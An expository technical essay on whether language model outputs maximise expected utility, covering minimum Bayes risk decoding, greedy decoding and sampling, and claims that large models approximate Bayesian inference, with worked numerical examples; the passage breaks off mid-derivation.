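# Language model generation as expected-utility maximisation, and whether large models approximate Bayesian inference

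## What is being claimed

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a piece of text. Chatbots and translation systems use such models to write, and could produce many different replies to almost any prompt. Researchers often assume, following decision theory, that the reply produced is the one with the highest expected utility under the model's own probabilities. Roughly, this is the reply that would score best on average if those probabilities were right. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, adopt this assumption explicitly and describe it as "common, albeit implicit" in work on text generation. They also mention a belief that could support it, that high-capacity language models approximate Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for revising probabilities as evidence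 comes in.

The expected-utility assumption is about which output the system produces, while the Bayesian claim is about the probabilities behind that output. Evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other.

### Predictions, utilities and choices

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the step-by-step probabilities (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *It's MBR All the Way Down*). For instance, the probability of "New York" is the probability of "New" times the probability of "York" given "New". The probabilities of all possible responses make up the model's predictive distribution, written p_M(y | prompt), where y is a response. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model gives probability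 0.40 to "Sydney", 0.35 to "Canberra" and 0.25 to "It's Canberra".

Utility is a number that scores how good an output is. In this literature it usually measures how similar the output is to a correct response. For the question about Australia, a sensible utility is 1 if the output names the same city as the correct response and 0 if it doesn't. This utility ignores wording because the person asking presumably doesn't care about it.

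Expected utility is the average utility of an output, weighted by the probability of each possible correct response. "Sydney" has an expected utility of 0.40, and "Canberra" has 0.60 because it agrees with both responses that name Canberra. The expected-utility rule therefore picks "Canberra", even though "Sydney" is the single most probable string. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) contrasts picking the most probable string with maximising expected utility as different decision rules, where a decision rule is any method of choosing one output from a distribution.

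The calculation uses the 0.40 on "Sydney", which is the probability that this text comes next, as the probability that Sydney is the correct answer. Wang and Holmes make this step explicit by treating p_M as a subjective belief about the true distribution of responses. The step is often harmless, but if people frequently write that Sydney is the capital, a model that predicts human text very well will put a lot of probability on "Sydney", and the rule cannot correct for this.

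The decision theory comes mainly from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage separated states of the world, which the agent cannot control and is uncertain about, from outcomes, which are what the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Buchak retells Savage's example of a cook who must decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelet without knowing if the egg is rotten. Breaking it leads to a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a ruined omelet if it is rotten. The expected utility of breaking the egg is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by the probability of the corresponding state. In text generation, the unknown state is which response is correct, the act is the output, and the outcome is how well the output matches the correct response.

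Savage also proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. One axiom rules out preferring A to B and B to C but C to A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

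Savage's theorem derives probabilities from preferences. Work on language models instead takes the probabilities from the model and the utility function from a researcher, then uses them to determine the choice. The theorem gives a reason to think that consistent choices maximise expected utility, but no reason to think that a language model's outputs satisfy the theorem's axioms.

### Three readings of the expected-utility assumption

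The claim that a language model's output maximises expected utility could be advice, a working assumption or a factual report. Buchak distinguishes normative, interpretive and descriptive uses of decision theory, and the same distinction fits language models well.

On the prescriptive reading (Buchak's "normative"), the model *should* output the response with the highest expected utility. In their formal set-up, Wang and Holmes write that if p_M is trustworthy enough, the ideal response is the one that maximises expected utility under it. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) recommends the same kind of rule for language model outputs, with the caveat that an output that is optimal for one utility function may not be optimal for another. Observing what chatbots do could not refute a prescription like this. A critic would have to argue that the probabilities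 are unreliable, or that the utility function leaves out something people care about.

On the interpretive reading, a researcher *assumes* that the output was the best choice by the model's own probabilities, and uses that assumption to work out how uncertain the model is. Wang and Holmes use it to obtain the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss that any available output can achieve, where loss is negative utility. In the Australian example, if a wrong city counts as a loss of 1 and the right city as 0, the best answer is "Canberra" and the Bayes risk is 0.40. This risk measures uncertainty about the city and excludes uncertainty about whether to begin with "It's". *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) uses one calculation both to select a response and to report its Bayes risk.

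Philosophers have long interpreted people in a similar way. In 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly someone believes something by the bets they would accept. Buchak argues that this kind of interpretation only requires people to be approximately rational. Someone who usually gets up at seven to run but occasionally oversleeps still prefers to exercise in the morning.

Ramsey had to infer both beliefs and values from choices, but a researcher can sample directly from a language model's probabilities and takes the utility from the user or the task. The resulting uncertainty is therefore relative to a utility that comes from outside the model, and it does not require the model to have goals.

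On the descriptive reading, language models actually produce the output with the highest expected utility. This is an empirical claim, and the ordinary way of generating text counts against it. A system that draws a response at random from p_M would answer "Sydney" four times in ten, whether or not that answer has the highest expected utility. Wang and Holmes can fit random sampling into their framework only by restricting the set of candidate outputs to the one response the system drew. This restriction is useful for measuring the uncertainty of a system that samples, but it makes the descriptive claim empty, because any output maximises expected utility when it is the only candidate.

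Buchak identifies a parallel problem in the human case. If a theorist can redescribe outcomes as finely as needed, no pattern of choices can violate expected-utility theory, and the theory becomes uninformative. The descriptive reading is informative only if someone fixes the alternatives and the utility before looking at the output.

The assumption can be called common partly because Bertsch and colleagues showed that several popular generation methods are special cases of expected-utility choice, even though their inventors did not present them that way. One is self-consistency, which samples several worked solutions to a problem and returns the most frequent final answer. This is good evidence that the rule is implicit in those methods, but little evidence that it applies to a model that answers once without such a procedure.

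The field's vocabulary also makes it easy to confuse one reading with another. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023), for example, describes the predictive distribution as reflecting a model's "beliefs" (the quotation marks are in the original) and the generation of a string as a decision. This language fits the interpretive reading, but a reader can easily take it for a description of what happens inside the system.

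The readings are not fully independent. Buchak notes that if people's choices depend so heavily on presentation that no stable beliefs and desires fit them, the descriptive finding undermines the interpretive project too. The same should hold for language models. An interpreter can tolerate occasional lapses, but could attribute few stable beliefs to a model whose probabilities shifted whenever someone reworded the question.

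### The Bayesian claim

Bayesian inference starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the data. For example, suppose someone picks at random between a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides, so the prior for the two-headed coin is 1/2. They flip the coin and it lands heads. The two-headed coin was certain to land heads and the fair coin had a 1/2 chance, so the posterior for the two-headed coin is 2/3.

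To forecast the next toss, a Bayesian averages the forecasts of the two hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability, which gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. This forecast is called the posterior predictive. It is the part of Bayesian inference that matters most here, because a language model forecasts what comes next.

The connection with language models is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights (the numerical parameters set during training). *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ending with "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt contained no instruction to supply nationalities.

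Xie and colleagues explain this by supposing that each training document has a hidden "concept", something like the format and subject of a short biography, which shapes all the text in it. A good predictor must work out the concept from the text so far. For a finite list of concepts, its forecast is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over the concepts. This is the coin calculation again, with concepts in place of coins. As the prompt accumulates examples of names with nationalities, the posterior concentrates on the concept that produces them, and "Polish" becomes more likely than, say, "a physicist".

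The theory assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, which makes its forecasts posterior predictive forecasts by construction. Xie and colleagues' proofs address the harder question of why the inference should still arrive at the right concept when prompts look so unlike ordinary documents. For example, a prompt can jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which biographies rarely do.

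The Bayesian claim concerns how a trained model's probabilities respond to a prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this claim does not imply that training is itself a Bayesian update over the network's weights. It also points out that Xie and colleagues' result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states a strong version of the claim, that a sufficiently expressive transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) can approximate the posterior predictive if it has trained on many tasks. This does not establish that a particular model does so, and anyone who wants to rely on that model's probabilities needs to know whether it does.

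Researchers dispute whether large language models approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the claim and reported violations in models including GPT-4. Wang and Holmes also cite the claim as possible support for the expected-utility assumption. This is consistent with how they interpret the same experiments, which they take to show that the claim holds when the model fills in only a few missing observations. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context.

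### How the two claims connect

The expected-utility rule is only as good as the probabilities it uses. If a language model's predictive distribution were a posterior predictive, the model would be combining the evidence in the prompt with its prior consistently, which would be a reason to trust its probabilities. The Bayesian claim therefore supports the prescriptive and interpretive readings of the expected-utility assumption, but it does not show that models choose their outputs by the rule.

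Wang and Holmes say explicitly that the rule does not require the language model to be Bayesian. They need p_M to be the best available model of the correct response, and they note that a non-Bayesian language model might represent a person's beliefs better than any available Bayesian model. This seems right. A farmer deciding when to harvest should use the most accurate weather forecast available, even if the forecasters produced it by combining simulations with rules of thumb. The argument concerns the beliefs of the person relying on the probabilities, so it holds whether or not the language model believes anything.

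Following Bayes' rule doesn't make forecasts trustworthy either, unless the prior leaves room for the truth. Someone who is certain at the start that a coin is fair will still forecast heads with probability 1/2 after a hundred heads in a row, despite following the rule perfectly. Xie and colleagues similarly need to assume that the concept behind the prompt is among those in the model's prior.

A Bayesian predictor can still choose badly. If there is a prize for guessing the next toss in the earlier example, where the forecast for heads was 5/6, always guessing heads wins with probability 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing at random, with heads five times in six and tails otherwise, wins only about 72% of the time (5/6 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/6), even though the forecast is the same. A language model guesses in this second way when it samples an answer from its predictive distribution. *Training Language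 Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that accurate prediction is not sufficient for good decisions, and reports that small language models acted against probabilities they had stated themselves.

Conversely, an agent can choose well without being Bayesian. A gambler who always calls heads out of superstition makes the same guess as the expected-utility maximiser without calculating anything. Buchak cites a more thorough example from the philosopher Lyle Zynda, in which an agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the agent does not maximise expected utility relative to them. Its preferences still match those of an agent who maximises expected utility with proper probabilities. A model could therefore produce outputs that all look optimal without anything like Bayesian beliefs.

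## Choosing an output by expected utility

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding applies the expected-utility rule to text generation. Decoding means getting an output from a model's probabilities. MBR decoding picks the output with the lowest expected loss, which is also the one with the highest expected utility because loss is negative utility. Since a system that uses MBR decoding follows the rule by design, researchers can test whether the rule leads to better text.

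### The rule and its approximations

Write u(y′, y) for the utility of output y′ when the correct response is y. MBR decoding chooses

y* = argmax over y′ of Σ p_M(y | prompt) × u(y′, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, and "argmax" means the y′ that makes the sum largest. No human has to write a correct response. As Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, explain, the references come from the model itself.

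Nobody can evaluate this sum exactly, because the number of possible texts is unlimited. In practice the algorithm has five steps:

1. Sample a set of candidate outputs from the model.
2. Sample a set of pseudo-references, which stand in for the unknown correct response. Many implementations reuse the candidates here.
3. Score every candidate against every pseudo-reference with the utility function.
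4. Average the scores of each candidate.
5. Output the candidate with the highest average.

Scoring N candidates against M pseudo-references takes N × M evaluations of the utility function. With 256 of each, that is 65,536 evaluations for a single sentence, in addition to generating the samples. The utility function may itself be a neural network, so these evaluations can require a lot of compute.

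The algorithm approximates the formula in two ways. It averages over sampled pseudo-references instead of computing the exact expectation, and it searches only the sampled candidates instead of all possible texts. Bertsch and colleagues point out that the pseudo-references should represent the whole distribution, including its stranger parts, while the candidates only need to be good. In their experiments they therefore drew the pseudo-references from the unmodified distribution and the candidates at a lower "temperature", which makes likely tokens even likelier. The choice of candidates seems to matter a lot. Wiher and colleagues had earlier found that MBR with a utility called BEER did worse than ordinary search on a summarisation task. Bertsch and colleagues used the same model, data and utility with different candidates, and it did better.

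More samples reduce the error from both approximations, but not any error from using the model's probabilities in place of the unknown true ones. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) also describes this substitution explicitly.

### An example with four years

Suppose someone asks what year a building opened, and a model gives probability 0.30 to 1901, 0.25 to 1950, 0.25 to 1951 and 0.20 to 1952. The utility of an answer is 1 for the exact year, 0.8 for a year off by one, and 0 otherwise.

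| Answer | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1950 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.45 |
| 1951 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.20) = 0.61 |
| 1952 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40 |

MBR decoding picks 1951, which has more than twice the expected utility of 1901, the most probable answer. Sampling one answer at random gives an average utility of 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.61 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.435, so in this case even random sampling is better than choosing the most probable answer.

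The answer 1951 has the highest expected utility because other candidate answers are close to it, even though it is less likely than 1901 to be exactly right. In a quiz that gives no credit for near misses, 1901 would be the better choice.

Sampling can also miss a better answer in this example. With ten samples, there is about a 6% chance that 1951 never comes up. Suppose the ten are 1901 four times, 1950 three times and 1952 three times. The algorithm then returns 1901, with an estimated utility of 0.40. The answer 1951 would have scored 0.48 against the same ten pseudo-references, but it was not among the candidates.

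### Which familiar methods are special cases

If the utility is 1 for an identical text and 0 for anything else, the expected utility of an output is its probability. MBR decoding then returns the most probable text, which makes it the same as maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Kumar and Byrne used this equivalence to argue against MAP decoding in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004). Under this utility, a good translation that differs from the reference by one word scores 0, the same as nonsense.

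Majority voting over final answers (self-consistency) is another special case, in which the utility is 1 if two worked solutions reach the same final answer and 0 otherwise, however different their reasoning. Bertsch and colleagues use this equivalence to explain why voting had worked better in experiments with samples drawn from close to the model's own distribution than with the outputs of a search for probable texts, a result that previously had no theoretical explanation. The result makes sense if the votes estimate the model's probabilities, because those estimates are unbiased only when the samples follow the model's distribution. In the example of the four years, voting would return 1901, because it also gives no credit for near misses.

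Reward-weighted voting adds a reward model, a separate network that scores outputs. Each sampled solution counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the solution's reward. If six of ten solutions give answer A with a reward of 0.3 each, and four give answer B with a reward of 0.7 each, B wins by 2.8 to 1.8. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as MBR with a utility equal to the pseudo-reference's reward when its answer matches the candidate's, and 0 otherwise.

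The algebra is correct, but this is an odd utility, because the value of agreeing with the correct response depends on how highly the reward model rates that response. It is more natural to treat the reward as a correction to the probabilities. Multiplying each response's probability by its reward, rescaling, and then taking an ordinary majority vote gives exactly the same choice. On this interpretation the system maximises expected utility, but not under the model's own predictive distribution. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues make the change of distribution explicit in their own method, which applies MBR under

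p*(y) ∝ p_M(y | prompt) × exp(R(y)/β),

where R is the reward and a smaller β gives the reward more influence.

The title of Bertsch and colleagues' paper suggests that modern generation is MBR "all the way down", but how well that holds depends on the method.

| Method | Utility | Distribution | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable text | 1 if the texts are identical | The model's | Exact, if the search succeeds |
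| Majority voting (self-consistency) | 1 if the final answers match | The model's | Exact |
| Range voting | A "voter" output's score for a candidate | Equal weight on each voter | Exact in form |
| Choosing among the outputs of several models | Similarity of outputs | A mixture of the models | Exact for the mixture |
| Reward-weighted voting | 1 if the final answers match | The model's, reweighted by reward | Exact for the new distribution |
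| *AMRs Assemble!* (combines sentence parsers) | How probable a parser finds a candidate | A set of parsers, not of outputs | Loose |
| Best-of-N (return the highest-reward sample) | Reward of the candidate alone | Plays no part in the scoring | Loose |
| Averaging weights or token probabilities | None | None | Outside the framework |

Bertsch and colleagues call *AMRs Assemble!* a relaxation of MBR and say that averaging the weights or token probabilities of several models cannot be put in MBR form. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues describe best-of-N as a variant of MBR, but it fits the formula only with a utility that ignores the correct response, so averaging over pseudo-references changes nothing. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* makes the same criticism of one-sided utilities in general, saying that they no longer take uncertainty into account.

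The claim is right about methods that generate several complete outputs and choose one by agreement. The loose fits are weak evidence, because any method would fit if the utility could be chosen freely enough. Buchak identified this problem in the human case.

Bertsch and colleagues also relate MBR to density estimation, a statistical technique for finding where data points crowd together. One of the ensemble methods in the table began as this technique. In this view, MBR searches for the most crowded region of the distribution, and the utility function determines which outputs count as close. In the example, 1951 is in the middle of such a region.

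### From speech recognition to translation

MBR decoding entered speech and language processing in the 1990s. Researchers usually judge speech recognisers by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, but a recogniser that outputs the most probable sentence is not minimising that rate. In 2000 Vaibhava Goel and William Byrne instead searched the recogniser's network of alternative transcriptions for the one with the lowest expected word error rate. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) reports that their method consistently improved on the most probable transcription in tests on Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone speech.

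Kumar and Byrne brought the method to translation. Their baseline system produced the 1,000 most probable English translations of each Chinese sentence, and they used MBR with different loss functions to choose among them. Choosing by BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with reference translations, raised the BLEU score from 31.2 to 31.5, a gain equal to the margin of error (±0.3, for a 70% confidence interval). A loss function that compares the grammatical structure of sentences reduced their measure of structural errors from 69.0% to 68.0%, but lowered BLEU to 30.7. In most cases, selecting by a measure gave the best results on that measure.

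The case for MBR became stronger when machine translation moved to neural networks, because their most probable outputs were surprisingly bad. These systems normally used beam search, which builds a translation token by token and keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step. Searching more thoroughly often made the translations worse. In 2019 Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne showed that for many sentences the most probable translation was the empty string.

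Many researchers took this as a sign that the models were defective, but Eikema and Aziz argued that the main fault lay in the decision rule. A sentence can have an enormous number of acceptable translations, and the probability is divided among them. If the empty string has probability 1 in 1,000, and 10,000 good translations share the rest equally, each good translation is less probable than the empty string, even though the model produces a good translation 99.9% of the time.

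Their measurements fit this explanation. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. The distinct translations in those samples covered, on average, 7% to 9% of the total probability for English and German, and less than 1% for the other two language pairs, which had much less training data. The beam search translation appeared among the samples for fewer than half of the English–German sentences and fewer than one in ten of the others. The empty string appeared for some sentences, but only about once in 1,000 samples.

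They then tried MBR with 30 samples, using the similarity measure METEOR both as the utility and to evaluate the results. Averaged over all the test sets, MBR scored 28.8, beam search 28.6 and a single random sample 22.4. The gap between MBR and beam search varied widely by language pair. MBR beat beam search by 3.6 points from English into Nepali and by 4.5 from English into Sinhala, but lost by 2 to 3.5 points between English and German and slightly from Nepali and Sinhala into English. Beam search also reached 29.7 with systems trained in a slightly different and more common way. The experiment therefore showed that the models' distributions held more useful information than their most probable outputs, but it did not show that MBR was the better method overall.

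These results describe the translation systems of 2020, and the advantage does not always carry over to other systems. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Google's Gemma 3 4B had the same COMET score, 0.848, with beam search and MBR when translating from Finnish to English. COMET is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

### What the guarantees cover

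Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, asked how quickly the sampled version approaches the ideal one. They measure the shortfall as regret. This is the expected utility of the best possible output minus that of the output the algorithm chose, with both averages taken over the distribution of human responses. Their main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

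regret ≤ 3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W,

where n is the number of samples. W is the distance between the model's distribution and the human one, and d is explained below. For large n the first term dominates the sampling error. It shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many samples. The size of the space of possible texts does not appear in the bound, which helps explain why a few dozen or a few hundred samples can be useful at all.

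The theorem assumes that the utility lies between 0 and 1 and is an inner product of embeddings. The second condition means that some function turns each text into a list of d numbers, and the utility of one text given another is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers. The authors say that certain similarity scores satisfy these assumptions but that COMET and other leading translation metrics do not, so the theorem does not apply to some of the utilities researchers most want to use.

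The bound is also loose for realistic values, so it is more useful for describing how the error shrinks than for estimating how large it is. With d = 768, a common embedding size, and 256 samples, the middle term alone is about 10, although regret cannot exceed 1. Bringing that term below 0.1 would take roughly 26,000 samples. Ichihara and colleagues used d = 4 in their simulations and acknowledge that they have not proved the bound to be tight.

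The limited candidate set causes a further problem. One step of the derivation requires the chosen output to score at least as well on the sampled pseudo-references as the ideal output does. This holds if the ideal output is one of the candidates, but it can fail if the model never produced it, as with 1951 in the unlucky sample of ten. The theorem accounts for the error from averaging over a sample, but assumes the ideal output is among the candidates.

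Ichihara and colleagues also find that, once n is large enough, their upper bound on regret is smaller for MBR than for MAP decoding. This is weak evidence that MBR is better, because both bounds shrink at the same rate and a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller error. The two regrets also measure different things, a difference in probability for MAP and a difference in utility for MBR.

Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues give a different kind of guarantee for the reward-adjusted method. As the number of samples grows, each candidate's estimated score converges to its exact expected utility under p*. They do not say how fast. They add that with a perfect reward model, the method would always find the right answer in the limit, provided the language model gives that answer some probability. Best-of-N would too under those conditions, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer either method.

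### Gains in recent experiments

In 2023, Bertsch and colleagues reported clear gains from MBR on news summaries. With 30 candidates and 30 pseudo-references, MBR raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, from 43.98 for the usual token-by-token method to 46.89. MBR also used ROUGE-1 as its utility, but the summaries scored better on a neural metric too. For translation from Romanian, the gain over beam search was only half a BLEU point.

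More recent work has found larger improvements where answers have a structure that allows partial credit. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* describes experiments on questions with several correct answers, such as which oceans border the United States. The method converts each of 20 sampled replies into a set of answers and counts every wrong or missing answer as one error. The set with the lowest expected error contains each answer that appears in at least half of the samples. The method can therefore choose a set that matches none of the samples, and the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of samples instead of its square.

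With Gemma 3 4B, beam search made 0.892 errors per question on average. Ordinary MBR, which had to choose one of the sampled sets, made 0.838, and the constructed set made 0.729. The differences were smaller with Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, a stronger model, at 0.581, 0.551 and 0.525 errors respectively. The improvement was greatest on questions where the samples disagreed most. Strong disagreement can also produce an empty set. If three samples are Pacific, Atlantic and Indian, no ocean appears in at least half of them, so the system gives no answer.

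MBR brought no such gain on trivia questions with a single correct answer, where it amounts to a majority vote. Gemma 3 4B got 63.2% of the questions wrong with MBR and 62.7% wrong with beam search. This fits the example of the four years. MBR can improve on the most probable answer only if the probability is spread out and some outputs are close to many others.

Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested their reward-adjusted method on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using models with up to 14 billion parameters and as many as 256 samples per problem. The strongest existing method was sometimes best-of-N and sometimes reward-weighted voting, and the new method mostly equalled or slightly beat whichever was better. With a strong maths model and a well-matched reward model, a variant that stops sampling once it has enough high-reward solutions needed only one sample for all but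 the hardest 15% of problems. On programming problems, best-of-N was the strongest existing method. The new method stayed close to it, and did better with the smaller model and with larger numbers of samples. The variant drew far too many samples on these problems because the reward model, which was trained on mathematics, gave very low scores.

The number of pseudo-references also matters. With too few, the estimate of expected utility can be so poor that maximising it does worse than no selection, even on the metric used to select. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) reports results for English-to-German translation with 256 candidates per sentence. Without selection, the BLEU score was 23.2. Selecting by BLEU gave 21.5 with four pseudo-references, 23.5 with 32 and 24.1 with 256.

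### When the probabilities or the utility are wrong

Suppose that in the example of the four years, the model assigns too low a probability to 1901, and that the true probabilities are 0.70 for 1901 and 0.10 for each of the others. The answer 1951 then has a true expected utility of only 0.26, compared with 0.70 for 1901. Drawing more samples from the model would only make the system more likely to pick 1951.

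W plays this role in the theorem of Ichihara and colleagues. It is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. Moving probability between two responses adds little to W if every output has nearly the same utility for both. Dividing probability wrongly between two phrasings of the same answer therefore adds little, but dividing it wrongly between 1901 and 1951 can add a lot. W does not depend on n.

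Overconfidence is a common error in the distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* is partly about automatic peer review, where human reviewers often disagree about a paper's score. When asked directly to predict the score, Qwen3-14B put nearly all its probability on one value, so averaging over its distribution is hardly different from using that value alone.

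*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) deals with unreliable probabilities by using several versions of a model, with weights drawn from an approximate posterior. The method therefore averages over models that are plausible given the training data. With four models and 20 outputs from each, pooling the outputs and comparing every pair takes 80 × 80 = 6,400 utility evaluations, while comparing outputs only within each model and then adding up the results takes 1,600. Daheim and colleagues report better outputs and fewer hallucinations (made-up content), with larger gains when the models' predictions were more diverse. However, averaging cannot correct an error that all the models share, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia because their training text did.

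Another response is to choose the output whose utility is highest in the worst plausible case. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* reports that this cautious approach can backfire in tutoring and peer review because it favours generic outputs. A vague review is never badly wrong, whatever score the paper deserves, but it doesn't help the author much. Maximising expected utility tended to work better.

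More samples do not remove errors in the utility function either. Ichihara and colleagues derive a separate bound for this case. It includes a term that depends on the largest difference between the true utility and its substitute, and this term does not change as n grows.

Soetedjo and colleagues measured the effect in translation. Selecting by COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points over the baseline but lowered BLEU by 0.5. Selecting by BLEURT, another neural metric, raised BLEURT by 7.4 and lowered BLEU by 1.4. They call this effect "metric overfitting". In one of their examples, selecting by chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, led to a German sentence with the stilted verb "postponieren" for "postpone".

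The name is fair, but the damage was limited. Selecting by COMET also improved all four of the other metrics tested, by between 0.5 and 4.9 points, so some of the gain was probably real. BLEU is also a crude measure that penalises good paraphrases. Human judgements are better evidence. Bertsch and colleagues cite experiments by Markus Freitag and colleagues in which people preferred other MBR settings to those with the best metric scores. They also cite a finding that selecting by COMET led to more mistakes in names and numbers, to which COMET is not very sensitive. Such mistakes can matter more to a reader than a small gain in fluency.

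Soetedjo and colleagues propose treating the table of pairwise scores as a noisy signal and keeping only its strongest patterns before averaging. They report that this improves scores on the other metrics when the utility is a neural metric, but works less well for measures of word overlap.

Sakai and colleagues see a different flaw. Metrics such as BLEU give a different score if the candidate and the reference are swapped, and standard MBR uses only one direction. They add the reverse direction with adjustable weights, and suggest that a suitable weighting may improve results. Decision theory does not require symmetry, however, because the output is an act and the correct response is a state of the world. For example, carrying an umbrella when it stays dry is a much smaller mistake than going without one when it rains.

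## Sampling, reward training and what models do in practice

Unlike MBR decoding, ordinary text generation has no step that maximises expected utility, so the expected-utility assumption needs other support if it is meant to describe what models do. The usual ways of generating text might happen to produce the same outputs as maximising expected utility, or training might have shaped the probabilities so that likely outputs are also good ones.

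### Generating one token at a time

The system uses the model's probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a special token that marks the end.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues describe it as an approximate search for the most probable text, and the search can fail. Suppose someone asks who wrote a report, and the model's first token is "John" with probability 0.6 or "Mary" with probability 0.4. Three surnames are equally likely after "John", while "Shaw" always follows "Mary". Greedy decoding starts with "John" and ends with a full name of probability 0.2, although "Mary Shaw" has probability 0.4.

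Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability, so each complete response comes up as often as p_M implies. Developers usually adjust the probabilities first. Temperature scaling raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature T below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Truncation methods discard unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total.

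The table applies these methods to the earlier question about the capital of Australia, where "Canberra" has the highest expected utility.

| Method | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | "It's Canberra" | Either Canberra answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Nucleus sampling, total 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
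| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers use low temperatures and truncation because unlikely tokens are often mistakes. In this example, both adjustments make the wrong answer more common because the right answer is split between two phrasings. None of the methods compares whole responses or uses a utility function, so none can account for the fact that two of the responses name the same city.

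Greedy decoding still agrees with the expected-utility rule in many cases. The simplest is a multiple-choice question where the output is a single letter and only the right letter scores. A more general case is a response with a probability above one half. Each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half, since a product of probabilities can't exceed any of its factors, so greedy decoding will find it. This response also has the highest expected utility if the loss behaves like a distance, meaning that going from one response to another via a third is never shorter than going directly. Switching to an alternative at distance d increases the loss by d when the original response is correct, which is more than half the time, and reduces it by at most d otherwise. Greedy decoding is therefore a good approximation to the rule when the model puts most of its probability on one wording,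 but not when the probability is spread over many responses.

Sampling is consistent with expected-utility maximisation only if all the responses it might produce tie for the highest expected utility. Otherwise it sometimes produces a worse one. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer and could weigh the options explicitly there, though they still generate both the reasoning and the answer token by token. Tests of deliberate choices can examine whether they weigh options this way.

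### Agents that value randomness

A weaker version of the descriptive reading allows for random choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the economic concept of a perturbed utility maximiser. This agent chooses the probability of taking each available action to maximise its expected utility minus a penalty. The penalty depends on how the probabilities are spread and is typically larger when they are concentrated on a few actions.

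A standard choice of cost is based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If U(y) is the expected utility of output y, the agent chooses the distribution q that maximises

Σ q(y) U(y) + τ H(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y).

H is the entropy, and τ sets how much the agent values randomness. At the optimum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one output to another. This requires U(y) − τ log q(y) to be the same for every output, which gives

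q(y) ∝ exp(U(y)/τ).

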